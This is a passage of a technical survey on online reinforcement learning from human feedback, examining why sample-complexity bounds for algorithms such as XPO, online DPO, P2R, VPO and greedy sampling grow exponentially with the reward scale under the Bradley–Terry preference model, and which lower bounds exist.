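# Online RLHF with Large Reward Scales: Can Exploration Stay Sample-Efficient?

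## Learning from comparisons and the meaning of reward scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons are easier to give than grades on an absolute scale, and nobody has to write down a formula for a good answer. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes RLHF as instrumental in the success of instruction-following models such as InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

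In offline RLHF, developers collect the comparisons once and train on that fixed set. In online RLHF, the model being trained writes responses, annotators compare them, and the model trains on those comparisons before writing more, so it can reach responses that nobody thought to put into a dataset. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) hope that this process might gradually take models past what people can write themselves, since checking a proof or a program is often much easier than producing one. They identify the amount of human feedback that existing methods need as the obstacle.

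Theorists have therefore tried to prove that a well-designed algorithm needs few comparisons. Several have succeeded, but only when rewards are small. Their bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward and can reach tens of thousands when one response is clearly better than another. Since 2024, a series of papers has examined whether this factor is inherent to the problem, specific to particular algorithms, or only a product of the proofs.

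### One round of online RLHF

A policy π assigns to every prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A language model is a policy in this sense. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a pretrained model that its developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Each of T rounds then has four steps:

1. A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner draws one response from its current policy π_t and a second from a comparison policy.
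3. An annotator, human or model, picks the better of the two, which yields a single bit.
4. The learner adds the result to its data and computes the next policy.

The choice of comparison policy matters. The simplest online methods draw both responses from the current policy. XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, draws the second response from the reference policy, while Li and Yan draw it from the previous round's policy.

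Most of the theory treats a whole response as one action. This makes the problem a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and gets feedback only on those it chose. When the learner chooses pairs of actions and sees which one wins, the problem is called a dueling bandit. XPO also has a token-level analysis, in which each token is an action and the response is a sequence of actions.

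### From preferences to rewards

To learn from the bits, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden number, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of y beating y' depends on the difference:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap widens. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Doubling all rewards does change the probabilities.

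Learners usually estimate the reward by maximum likelihood, picking the candidate reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. This means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and recommends treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Real preferences violate the model in several ways, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two of them. Preferences can be cyclic, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Annotators also disagree, and pairwise choices cannot separate their individual tastes. The theorems about reward scale mostly assume that the model holds exactly.

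### The objective, and a policy that stands for a reward

A learner with an estimated reward could simply chase it. RLHF adds a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when π and the reference policy agree, and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. It is small in practice, and Li and Yan quote values of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT.

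This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential in the reward and renormalises:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the best policy at β = 1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference by e, about 2.7, in favor of the better response. At β = 0.02 the factor is e^50, so the best policy almost never produces the worse response unless the reference favors it by an enormous margin.

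Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x), a sum over every possible response, depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. We can therefore replace the reward in the likelihood with the policy's own log-ratios and train the policy directly on comparisons. This method, DPO, needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. Because every policy implies a reward function, a set of candidate policies can also be described as a set of candidate rewards. Algorithms that look like small changes to DPO can therefore inherit guarantees about reward learning.

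### Counting the cost of learning

Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy, the sum of J(best policy) − J(π_t) over all T rounds. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to find a policy within ε of the best. A bound on regret implies a bound on sample complexity. If regret is at most c√T, then a policy picked at random from the T rounds falls short by at most c/√T on average, so T = c²/ε² rounds are enough to bring the average shortfall down to ε. Because c is squared, an exponential factor in the regret bound is also squared in the sample count.

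Papers differ in how they measure a learner's shortfall. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the KL penalty, while Xie and colleagues and Li and Yan include it. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), which studies dueling bandits, counts both responses in a pair, so every poor response used for comparison adds to the shortfall. Win-rate regret differs more from these measures because it counts the lost probability of beating a given comparison policy instead of the lost reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts it to avoid the exponential factor.

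Low regret requires exploration. A learner that only samples from its current policy explores passively, and it may never produce a response to which the reference policy gives tiny probability. The standard remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the training objective for reward estimates under which some policy would do very well. The learner then acts on this optimistic estimate, and it either earns a high reward because the estimate is right or gets a comparison that exposes the error and lowers the estimate.

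Language models have far too many possible responses for a learner to learn about each separately. Under general function approximation, the learner has a class of candidate reward functions or policies, such as all settings of a neural network's weights. The theorems assume realizability, which means that the class contains the true one. Bounds for a finite class then grow with the logarithm of its size. But limiting the size doesn't ensure sample-efficient exploration, because the class can contain many policies that each specialise in responses the others never give, and a learner might have to try them one by one.

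Coverability is one way to measure this. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, started from an older quantity in offline learning, concentrability, which fixes a data distribution μ and takes the largest ratio between the probability that any policy in the class gives to an outcome and the probability under μ. Coverability is the smallest value of that ratio over all choices of μ. For single responses it reads

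C_cov = min over μ of max over π, x, y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

Taking the uniform distribution over A possible responses gives C_cov ≤ A, and taking an equal mixture of the N policies in the class gives C_cov ≤ N. C_cov can be much smaller if the policies resemble one another. It does not depend on the reference policy. For example, if there are two responses and the reference picks the better one once in a million draws, coverage measured against the reference is a million, but C_cov is at most 2. The 2022 paper proved that a learner can exploit low coverability without knowing the distribution that achieves it, with regret of order √(C_cov · T), up to logarithms and the length of an episode. A second measure, the eluder dimension, counts how many times a learner using a given function class can predict badly on new data despite having fitted all the earlier data.

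### Reward in units of log-odds

That 2022 theorem assumes that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning this is harmless. The learner sees the rewards, and if they run from 0 to 10 it can divide by ten. Under Bradley–Terry the division is not available, because preferences already fix the unit. Solving the model for the gap gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = log(p / (1 − p)),

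where p is the probability that y wins. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. If people prefer one response 99% of the time, the gap is about 4.6. At 99.9% it is about 6.9 and at 99.99% about 9.2, so each further factor of ten in the rarity of upsets adds roughly 2.3.

The reward scale R_max is the largest possible reward gap, so it measures how decisive preferences can get. It can be large even in ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with a unique correct solution, where one response can beat another almost every time. Label noise limits the gap that appears in the data, a limit the Bradley–Terry theorems do not include. If annotators mislabel one comparison in a hundred at random, a true preference of 99.99% appears as about 99%, and the apparent gap will not be much above 4.6 however much data is collected.

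When one response is almost always preferred, comparisons give little information about the size of the reward gap. Dividing an error in the estimated win probability by the sigmoid's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), gives the error in the estimated reward gap, and this slope is close to zero when the gap z is large.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|---|
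| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The inverse slope in the last column is roughly the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap with a standard error of one unit, because the variance of a single win-or-lose outcome, p(1 − p), equals the slope. At a gap of 10, one comparison is enough to see which response is better, but measuring the gap with that precision takes about 22,000 comparisons, of which the weaker response should win about one.

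κ, the largest inverse slope over all possible gaps, is about exp(R_max) when R_max is large. Papers define the reward range differently, which matters because κ grows exponentially with the width of that range. Ben Yahmed and colleagues let rewards run from −S to S, so their κ is about e^(2S), which exceeds 22,000 at S = 5 (R_max = 10). Chen and colleagues also centre rewards at zero, but their interval is −R_max/2 to R_max/2. Li and Yan use 0 to r_max.

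### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 0, 9 and 10. The learner must determine that the response with reward 10 is better than the one with reward 9, which it can do in two ways.

The learner can compare each good response with the worst one. The response worth 9 wins 99.988% of the time and the response worth 10 wins 99.995% of the time, a difference of about 0.0078 percentage points. After n comparisons of each, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(0.000169/n), which falls to the size of the difference only at n ≈ 28,000. By then, on average, the response worth 9 has lost about 3.5 times and the response worth 10 a little more than once, and those few losses are the only evidence about which is better. A difference of one standard error is still weak evidence, and reaching three would take nine times as many comparisons.

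The learner can instead compare the two good responses with each other. Their rewards differ by 1, so the better one wins 73% of the time. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√n, which shrinks to the 23-point excess over 50% at n ≈ 4.7, so about five comparisons replace the 28,000 previously needed for each response.

The difference between the two methods is much smaller when the reward scale is smaller. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, comparing the two good responses indirectly, through the worst one, takes about 14 comparisons of each. With rewards of 0, 4 and 5, it takes about 190. For a top reward of R and a runner-up one unit behind, the count approaches 1.26 · e^R as R grows. The two good responses are equally far apart in every case, and only their distance from the worst response changes.

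The direct comparison requires the learner to already be producing both good responses. The learner starts with the reference policy, which may nearly always give the response worth 0. Chen and colleagues note that when the second response is weak, the first wins consistently even if it is well short of the best, so the learner gets little guidance on how to improve. Li and Yan built one of their lower bounds on a close variant of this example, with rewards 0, r_max − 2 and r_max.

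The example also shows how the two kinds of regret differ. A learner that settles on the response worth 9 loses one unit of reward per round, or a million over a million rounds. Its win-rate regret against the worst response over the same rounds is about 78. Win-rate regret against a weak opponent can therefore be small while the loss of reward is large, so proving that win-rate regret is small is not enough to show that reward regret is small.

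### Three questions inside "large rewards"

A bound that is polynomial in R_max limits only how fast the required number of samples grows with R_max. It doesn't show whether the algorithm needs to know R_max or whether R_max must be finite, though discussions of RLHF with large rewards tend to conflate these three questions.

The question about growth assumes that the learner is given a correct R_max. It asks whether the number of comparisons must then grow like exp(R_max) or can grow like a fixed power of R_max. Chen and colleagues took up this open question from Xie and colleagues. The three-response example shows one way to learn that needs many comparisons and another that needs few, but it doesn't settle whether an algorithm can always find the one that needs few.

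Some algorithms also require a known R_max, whether their sample complexity bounds are exponential or polynomial in it. In XPO, the weight of the optimism bonus contains the factor e^(−2R_max), so setting it as the theorem prescribes requires knowing R_max. SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, has a polynomial guarantee, and its prescribed number of stages is R_max rounded up. Li and Yan search only among reward functions with values between 0 and r_max. Ben Yahmed and colleagues build a confidence set, a collection of reward functions compatible with the data, whose width includes the factor 2S + 1.

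A practitioner also can't easily estimate R_max from the data. Suppose one response beats another 1,000 times in a row. With 95% confidence, the true upset rate is below about 0.3%, so the reward gap is probably above 5.8, but it could be 7 or 50. If the practitioner guesses R_max too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If the guess is too high, the number of samples needed depends on the guess rather than the true value.

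Removing the upper limit altogether raises the harder question of whether any number of comparisons would be enough. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, in which the first always beats the second and both always beat the third. The learner chooses between a gamble, which gives the first or third outcome with equal probability, and a safe action, which always gives the second. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes fit the comparisons perfectly and make the safe action better, but rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well and make the gamble better. Even unlimited data cannot show which action is better, because that depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and the comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes.

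Their example uses a preference function that jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero away from the jump. Under Bradley–Terry with a finite R_max, the slope stays above 1/κ, but without a limit on rewards it can get arbitrarily close to zero. If both sets of rewards are multiplied by M, the smallest gap becomes M/2, and the chance that the lower-reward response wins even once in n comparisons is below n · e^(−M/2). For a million comparisons, M = 37 keeps that chance under 1%. The learner then almost certainly sees the same results in both cases and can only guess which one it is in, and a wrong guess loses M/4, or about 9 units of reward. With more comparisons, a larger M has the same effect.

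This argument depends on the gamble. If the learner could choose the first outcome outright, it would need to know only the order of the outcomes, and enormous gaps would make that order easier to see. Whether unlimited rewards prevent learning therefore depends on the setting and on how one measures loss. Most theorems avoid the issue by assuming a limit on rewards or something that implies one. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), for instance, proves that under its conditions the regret of a simple greedy method stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. One of those conditions implies that all the candidate rewards lie within a common finite range, and the constant is proportional to the largest gap.

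## Guarantees that grow exponentially with the reward scale

In most guarantees for online RLHF, the factor exponential in R_max comes from one step of the proof, which converts errors in win probability into errors in reward. XPO is a good algorithm for studying that step because its guarantee is otherwise strong. It covers general policy classes and does not require the reference policy to produce good responses already.

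### How XPO explores

Xie and colleagues changed online DPO in two places. One is the use of the reference policy for the second response, ỹ_i in round i. The other is the objective, since the learner chooses as its next policy the π that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i) − Σ log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

Both sums run over all rounds so far. The first is the optimism bonus, weighted by α. It favours policies that give less probability to responses the reference policy has already produced. The second is the ordinary DPO loss.

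This counts as optimism because of the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective. For the best policy π*, the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the same for every response y and equals the highest value of J that any policy can reach on that prompt. Replacing π* with another policy π and averaging over reference responses gives the value that π implies is reachable. Lowering log π(ỹ) raises this implied value, so among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus selects one with a high implied value.

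A reference policy might almost always answer a prompt with A when the only other response is B. As long as both responses in every pair are A, the DPO loss is log 2 per comparison for every policy, so the loss does not push online DPO away from its current policy. XPO's bonus breaks this tie in favor of the policy that puts the least probability on A, so the next round very likely produces a B and compares it with an A.

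Without the bonus, it can take many rounds for a B to appear. Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses where, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. XPO removes this exponential dependence on 1/β but keeps the separate exponential dependence on the reward scale.

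Drawing the second response from the reference policy also matters because, according to Xie and colleagues, a learner that draws both responses from its current policy can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. Their analysis also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed policy or from a uniform mixture of all the policies so far.

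### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with total rewards between 0 and R_max, and three other conditions. The first is realizability for the class Π of candidate policies.

The second assumption, bounded density ratios, requires |log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))| ≤ V_max/β for every candidate policy and every response. Since β times this log-ratio is the reward that the policy implies (up to a constant for each prompt), V_max caps the implied rewards. Xie and colleagues expect it to be no larger than about R_max for log-linear policies. The restriction is weak. With V_max = 10 and β = 0.02, it allows a policy's probability for a response to be up to e^500 times the reference policy's.

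The last assumption is that transitions are deterministic, so after the prompt arrives, only the learner's own choices are random. Text generation satisfies this because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Conversations with a live user would not satisfy it, and neither would web searches that return unpredictable results. In such settings, the link between reward and log-ratio no longer holds for each individual response, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO objective would need modifying.

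Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.1 shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy π̂ among those XPO produces satisfies, up to a constant,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

The main advance of Xie and colleagues' paper was to use the coverability C_cov in place of the coverage of the reference policy, which earlier online methods relied on and which can be as large as e^(V_max/β). They restate the result as a sample complexity of C_cov · log|Π|/ε², which omits the reward scale by treating it as a constant.

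### How the exponential enters the proof

Write Δ(y, y') for the true reward gap between two responses to a prompt, and Δ_π(y, y') for the gap that policy π implies through its log-ratios. The proof starts from an identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = (best reachable value − value implied by π) + E[Δ_π(y, y') − Δ(y, y')],

with y drawn from π and y' from the reference policy. The optimism bonus keeps the first bracket close to zero or below it. The second term remains, and it measures how much π overrates its own responses relative to those of the reference policy. In this way the proof bounds regret by reward error.

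When the learner chooses a policy, it has data only from earlier policies. Coverability lets us use that data to bound how much the chosen policies overrate their responses. Suppose that in every round the expected squared errors of Δ_π, summed over the pairs from all earlier rounds, total at most B, where B is at least V_max². Then the average overrating across T rounds is at most about √(C_cov · B · log T / T). A policy can overrate new responses badly only if they differ from everything in the data, and low coverability limits how often that can happen.

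It remains to bound B. The comparisons give information about win probabilities rather than rewards. If a policy π maximises the likelihood, then with probability 1 − δ its errors in win probability, σ(Δ_π) − σ(Δ), have expected squares that sum to at most 16 · log(|Π|/δ) over all earlier rounds. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 295, regardless of the number of rounds or the reward scale, so large rewards do not make winners harder to predict. The bonus adds a further term, which this figure excludes.

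The exponential comes in when the proof converts these errors back into rewards by dividing by the sigmoid's slope. The slope that applies lies at some point between the two gaps, and since nobody knows where, the proof divides by the smallest slope possible. The inequality that Xie and colleagues use, for R_max of at least 1, is

|Δ_π − Δ| ≤ 8 · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · |σ(Δ_π) − σ(Δ)|.

If a policy implies a reward gap of 14 where the true gap is 10, it is off by four units of reward, but its predicted win probability is off by only 0.0045 percentage points. Squaring the inequality makes B proportional to (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max), and taking the square root in the coverability step gives the factor in the theorem.

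The inequality has to hold for every possible pair, so the proof treats each comparison as if it came from the flattest part of the sigmoid, even if most of the learner's pairs have similar rewards. The more general version of the theorem, which also covers comparison against a mixture of earlier policies, contains the same e^(2R_max) for this reason. Better comparison policies might keep the reward gaps small, but the bound from this proof would not improve.

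The factor also does not come from the generality of the policy class. Xie and colleagues derive a bound proportional to R_max · e^(2R_max) for problems with finitely many states and actions, and the same factor when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

### The bound in numbers

Setting the right-hand side of the theorem equal to ε and solving for T gives a sample complexity of about

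(V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²,

up to constants and further logarithms. The table evaluates the part that depends on the reward scale, taking V_max = R_max. The last two columns show smaller exponents for comparison.

| R_max | Full factor, 4R_max² · e^(4R_max) | e^(4R_max) alone | e^(2R_max) | e^(R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 × 10^10 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 22,000 | 150 |
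| 10 | 9.4 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 22,000 |

The exponential factor is only a nuisance at R_max = 1, but it already makes the bound useless in practice at R_max = 5, where the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. For comparison, Xie and colleagues estimate that the preference data in ordinary RLHF totals tens of millions of tokens.

No candidate policy can fall short of the best by more than 6V_max, so the theorem is informative only when its bound is below that. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant, this takes more than 10^16 comparisons at R_max = V_max = 10, before multiplying by coverability and the logarithms.

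As the reward scale grows, the guarantee weakens and the prescribed bonus shrinks. The bonus's weight is proportional to β / ((V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max)), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹² at β = 0.02 and V_max = R_max = 10, and a further factor makes it smaller as T grows. When reward gaps are large, errors in the reward barely change the likelihood, so a larger bonus could outweigh the data. A bonus this small does little except break near-ties, as in the example with A and B. The theorem doesn't cover XPO with a noticeable bonus at this reward scale.

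The exponent of 4 is an artefact of the proof, and two changes reduce it to 1. The first is to apply the slope argument to a smaller range of implied gaps. Xie and colleagues use it for gaps up to 2R_max and treat larger ones separately, so they need the sigmoid's slope at 2R_max, which is about e^(−2R_max). But true gaps never exceed R_max, so the separate treatment can start at R_max + 1. The smallest slope is then e^(−R_max) up to a constant, and the number of comparisons grows like e^(2R_max).

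The second change is to measure errors in probability with the squared Hellinger distance between predicted and true outcomes, which the likelihood argument already bounds, instead of the squared error. When one response almost always wins, outcomes hardly vary, so a small error in the predicted win probability is easier to detect than its square suggests. The squared Hellinger distance accounts for this because, for small errors, it is about the squared probability error divided by 4p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. Since p(1 − p) equals the slope of the sigmoid, one factor of the slope cancels, and about e^(R_max) comparisons are enough.

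Further tightening of this kind can't help, because measuring a reward gap of size R_max to within one unit takes on the order of e^(R_max) comparisons. A learner that has to measure its largest gaps this precisely will need exponentially many comparisons under any analysis. XPO compares against the reference policy throughout, so if that policy is weak, the gaps in the data grow as the learner improves.

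### Other guarantees from the same period

The reduction that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 explicitly converts probabilities to rewards. An interface called P2R (Preference-to-Reward) sits between the annotators and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which runs as if it received rewards directly. P2R keeps a set of reward functions that are compatible with the annotators' answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a response, P2R checks whether all functions in the set give roughly the same difference between its reward and that of one fixed response, which a random policy produced at the start. If they do, P2R returns that difference without querying the annotators. Otherwise, annotators compare the two responses m times, and P2R inverts the sigmoid at the observed win rate to get a reward.

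Estimating the reward to within ε₀ requires a win rate accurate to about ε₀/κ. The number of repetitions m therefore grows as κ²/ε₀², and the total number of comparisons is also proportional to κ², or about e^(2R_max). At R_max = 10 this factor is 4.9 × 10^8, although measuring one such gap to within one unit takes only about 22,000 comparisons. The excess again arises because the analysis ignores how little the outcome of a lopsided comparison varies. P2R also resembles XPO in structure, in that it compares everything with one fixed response. A random policy supplied that response, so good responses will often beat it by a wide margin.

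This factor applies only to the number of comparisons. The learning algorithm generates exactly as many responses as it would with visible rewards, which is useful for language models because generating text is much cheaper than having people judge it. Wang and colleagues also consider annotators who rank K responses at once, which cuts the number of queries by up to a factor of K. To absorb the exponential factor this way, K would have to be comparable to m. They doubt the saving is real anyway, since it assumes that one person ranking many copies of the same two responses would judge each pair independently.

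Two other groups posted methods much like XPO in the same week of May 2024. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposed VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed SELM. Both methods add an exploration bonus to DPO. Xie and colleagues report that VPO's guarantee covers only linear contextual bandits and depends exponentially on the KL regularization parameter, and that SELM has no sample-complexity guarantee. They cite *Provably Sample Efficient RLHF via Active Preference Optimization* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) as an earlier example of a bound that is exponential in the reward scale.

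| Method | Setting of the guarantee | Exponential factor in the number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | General policy classes, deterministic transitions | e^(4R_max) |
| P2R | Reward classes with small eluder dimension | e^(2R_max) |
| Method of Das and colleagues | Tabular or linear problems | Exponential in R_max |
| VPO | Linear contextual bandits | Exponential in the KL regularization parameter |
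| SELM | Contextual bandits | No guarantee |

The exponents for XPO and P2R both reflect choices in the analysis, and the two guarantees apply to different classes of problems, so comparing the exponents does not show which algorithm is better.

### Greedy sampling and rewards between 0 and 1

Some newer bounds appear to avoid the problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the optimism bonus entirely. Their learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, adopts the policy that would be best if that estimate were correct, and draws the second response from the reference policy. This is essentially XPO with α = 0. Under Bradley–Terry they prove that the regret after T rounds is at most of order

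e^(1/β) · d · log(N · T/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate reward functions. The regret grows only with the logarithm of T, whereas the regret bounds behind most earlier results grow with √T.

The KL penalty makes this possible because it limits the regret of one round to 1/β times the squared reward error. Squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t, so their sum grows like log T. The penalty also keeps every policy worth considering close to the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, such a policy's probability for any response is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's. The reference policy will therefore eventually produce every response that could matter, so the learner needs no exploration bonus to find these responses.

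But Wu and colleagues define rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which is a strong assumption under Bradley–Terry. It means that the best response beats the worst at most 73.1% of the time, and that κ is at most 5.1. The exponential dependence on the reward scale therefore becomes a constant, which order-of-magnitude notation omits. Their theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover decisive preferences.

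Dividing larger rewards by R_max does not get around the assumption, because the win probability depends on the absolute size of the reward gap. The division replaces β with β/R_max in the objective, but it also turns the win probability into σ(R_max · gap), which is steeper than the curve in the theorem. If we instead redo the argument with a larger reward range, e^(1/β) becomes e^(R_max/β), and the bound of 5.1 on κ becomes roughly e^(R_max). At R_max = 10 and β = 0.02, these are e^500 and roughly e^10, so the flat sigmoid, which determines κ, would be the smaller problem.

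The factor e^(1/β) can be enormous even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At β = 0.02 it is about 5 × 10^21. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T, and the theorem guarantees something better only after something like 10^21 rounds. The same kind of exponential kept online DPO stuck in the example with two responses, and XPO adds its bonus to avoid it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. In their simulations, with six actions and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. But the factor is just 2.7 at β = 1, so these results are weak evidence about small KL weights.

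Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound. If the learner observes rewards directly, the regret of their greedy method is of order (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(N · T/δ), and they extend the analysis to Bradley–Terry comparisons. They too assume rewards between 0 and 1. They also find that greedy sampling has a better bound than methods that add an exploration bonus when the KL penalty is strong, and a worse one when it is weak. Since the best policy depends on rewards and KL weight only through r/β, raising the reward scale at a fixed β has the same effect on that policy as weakening the penalty. Their comparison therefore suggests that greedy sampling should do worst relative to bonus methods when rewards are large, although no theorem in either paper covers that case.

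### "An intrinsic feature"

In a footnote to Theorem 3.1 of their May 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and add that all earlier sample-complexity guarantees for the model share it, both offline and online. Their ICLR 2025 version keeps this wording and adds that the dependence is also a focal point of research on logistic bandits. In a logistic bandit, the learner picks a single action and sees a yes or a no. A sigmoid gives the probability of a yes, so the same difficulty arises where the sigmoid is flat.

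The footnote supports "intrinsic" only by citing other upper bounds. Those bounds show that the known proofs share a step, which the derivation above identifies. Proving that the exponential factor is intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model would require a lower bound, meaning a family of Bradley–Terry problems on which every algorithm needs exponentially many comparisons. The three-response example gives some reason to doubt that the factor is intrinsic, because comparing the two good responses directly required few samples at any reward scale.

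According to the footnote, the exponential is a property of the model, but Chen and colleagues treated it as an open question in 2025. Later proofs show that it depends on which pairs the learner compares. Sampling in the style of XPO or VPO can require a number of comparisons exponential in R_max, while SE-POPO, which keeps improving its comparison policy, needs only a polynomial number.

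## Lower bounds for particular exploration methods

An exponential upper bound may only reflect a loose proof. Showing that an algorithm fails requires a problem on which it keeps a poor policy for exponentially many rounds. Xie and colleagues constructed such a problem for online DPO in 2024. In September 2025, Li and Yan did the same for VPO and for the way XPO chooses its pairs.

All three constructions have a single prompt and two or three responses, so coverability is at most 3 and a large response space can't explain the long waits. Each proof defines an event in which nothing in the data so far would correct the learner, shows that the next policy makes this event likely to continue, and multiplies the probabilities over the rounds.

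### Online DPO without a bonus

Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues is based on the earlier example with a common response A and a rare response B. In the exact version, A has reward 1/2 and B has reward 1. The reference policy produces B with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The only candidate policies are the reference policy and the best policy, and training starts from the reference policy. Requiring β to be below about 0.087 keeps ε below one half.

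In round 1, online DPO draws both responses from the reference policy, and both are A with probability (1 − ε)². When both are A, the two candidates tie. The proof breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy, so round 2 starts with the same policy as round 1. When ε is small, the probability that this happens in each of the first 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%, and 1/(2ε) equals the ½ · exp(1/(8β)) in the proposition.

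Throughout that time the learner receives little more than 1/2. A policy that always gave B would get a reward of 1 and incur a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε) = 1/8, for a total of 7/8. For small β the shortfall is therefore about 3/8, and the 1/8 in the proposition is a lower bound that holds for every permitted β.

The tie-break matters because a learner that resolved ties the other way would switch to B after one round. In practice, though, training updates the current policy by gradient steps. A pair of identical responses gives a gradient of zero, so the policy naturally stays the same.

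For a fixed reference policy, the wait is about 1/(2ε) rounds at any β. It depends on β only because Xie and colleagues pick a worse reference policy, with a smaller ε, as β falls. The penalty for moving to B is β · log(1/ε), so B can be rarer and still be worth producing when β is smaller. The wait grows exponentially in 1/β because a worthwhile response can be that rare. If the reward gap were g instead of 1/2, ε could be nearly as small as exp(−g/β), and the wait would also grow exponentially with the reward gap.

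This result does not depend on the flat part of the sigmoid, because B beats A 62% of the time and one such win is enough for the learner to switch to the best policy. Xie and colleagues add that the same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of comparisons from each policy before updating it.

### VPO, with both responses from the current policy

Unlike online DPO, VPO has an optimism bonus. It draws both responses from the current policy and then picks the reward function r that maximises

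log-likelihood of the comparisons + α · (highest J that any policy reaches under r − average of r under π_cal).

Here π_cal is a fixed calibration policy. Without the subtraction, adding a constant to every reward would raise the bonus without lowering the likelihood. Cen and colleagues instead require the average reward under π_cal to be zero, which has the same effect as the subtraction. The calibration policy is used only in the bonus, not to generate responses for comparison.

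Li and Yan analyse VPO with candidate rewards between 0 and r_max. Their Example 1 has one good response with reward 1 and two poor ones with reward 0. The reference and initial policies are both uniform. The calibration policy gives each poor response with some probability p below 1/4, so it gives the good response more than half the time. By Proposition 1, if r_max/β is at least 3, then for any α above zero, with probability at least 4/(9e) (about 16%), every policy from round 2 to round ½ · exp(r_max/β) falls short of the best by at least 1/2.

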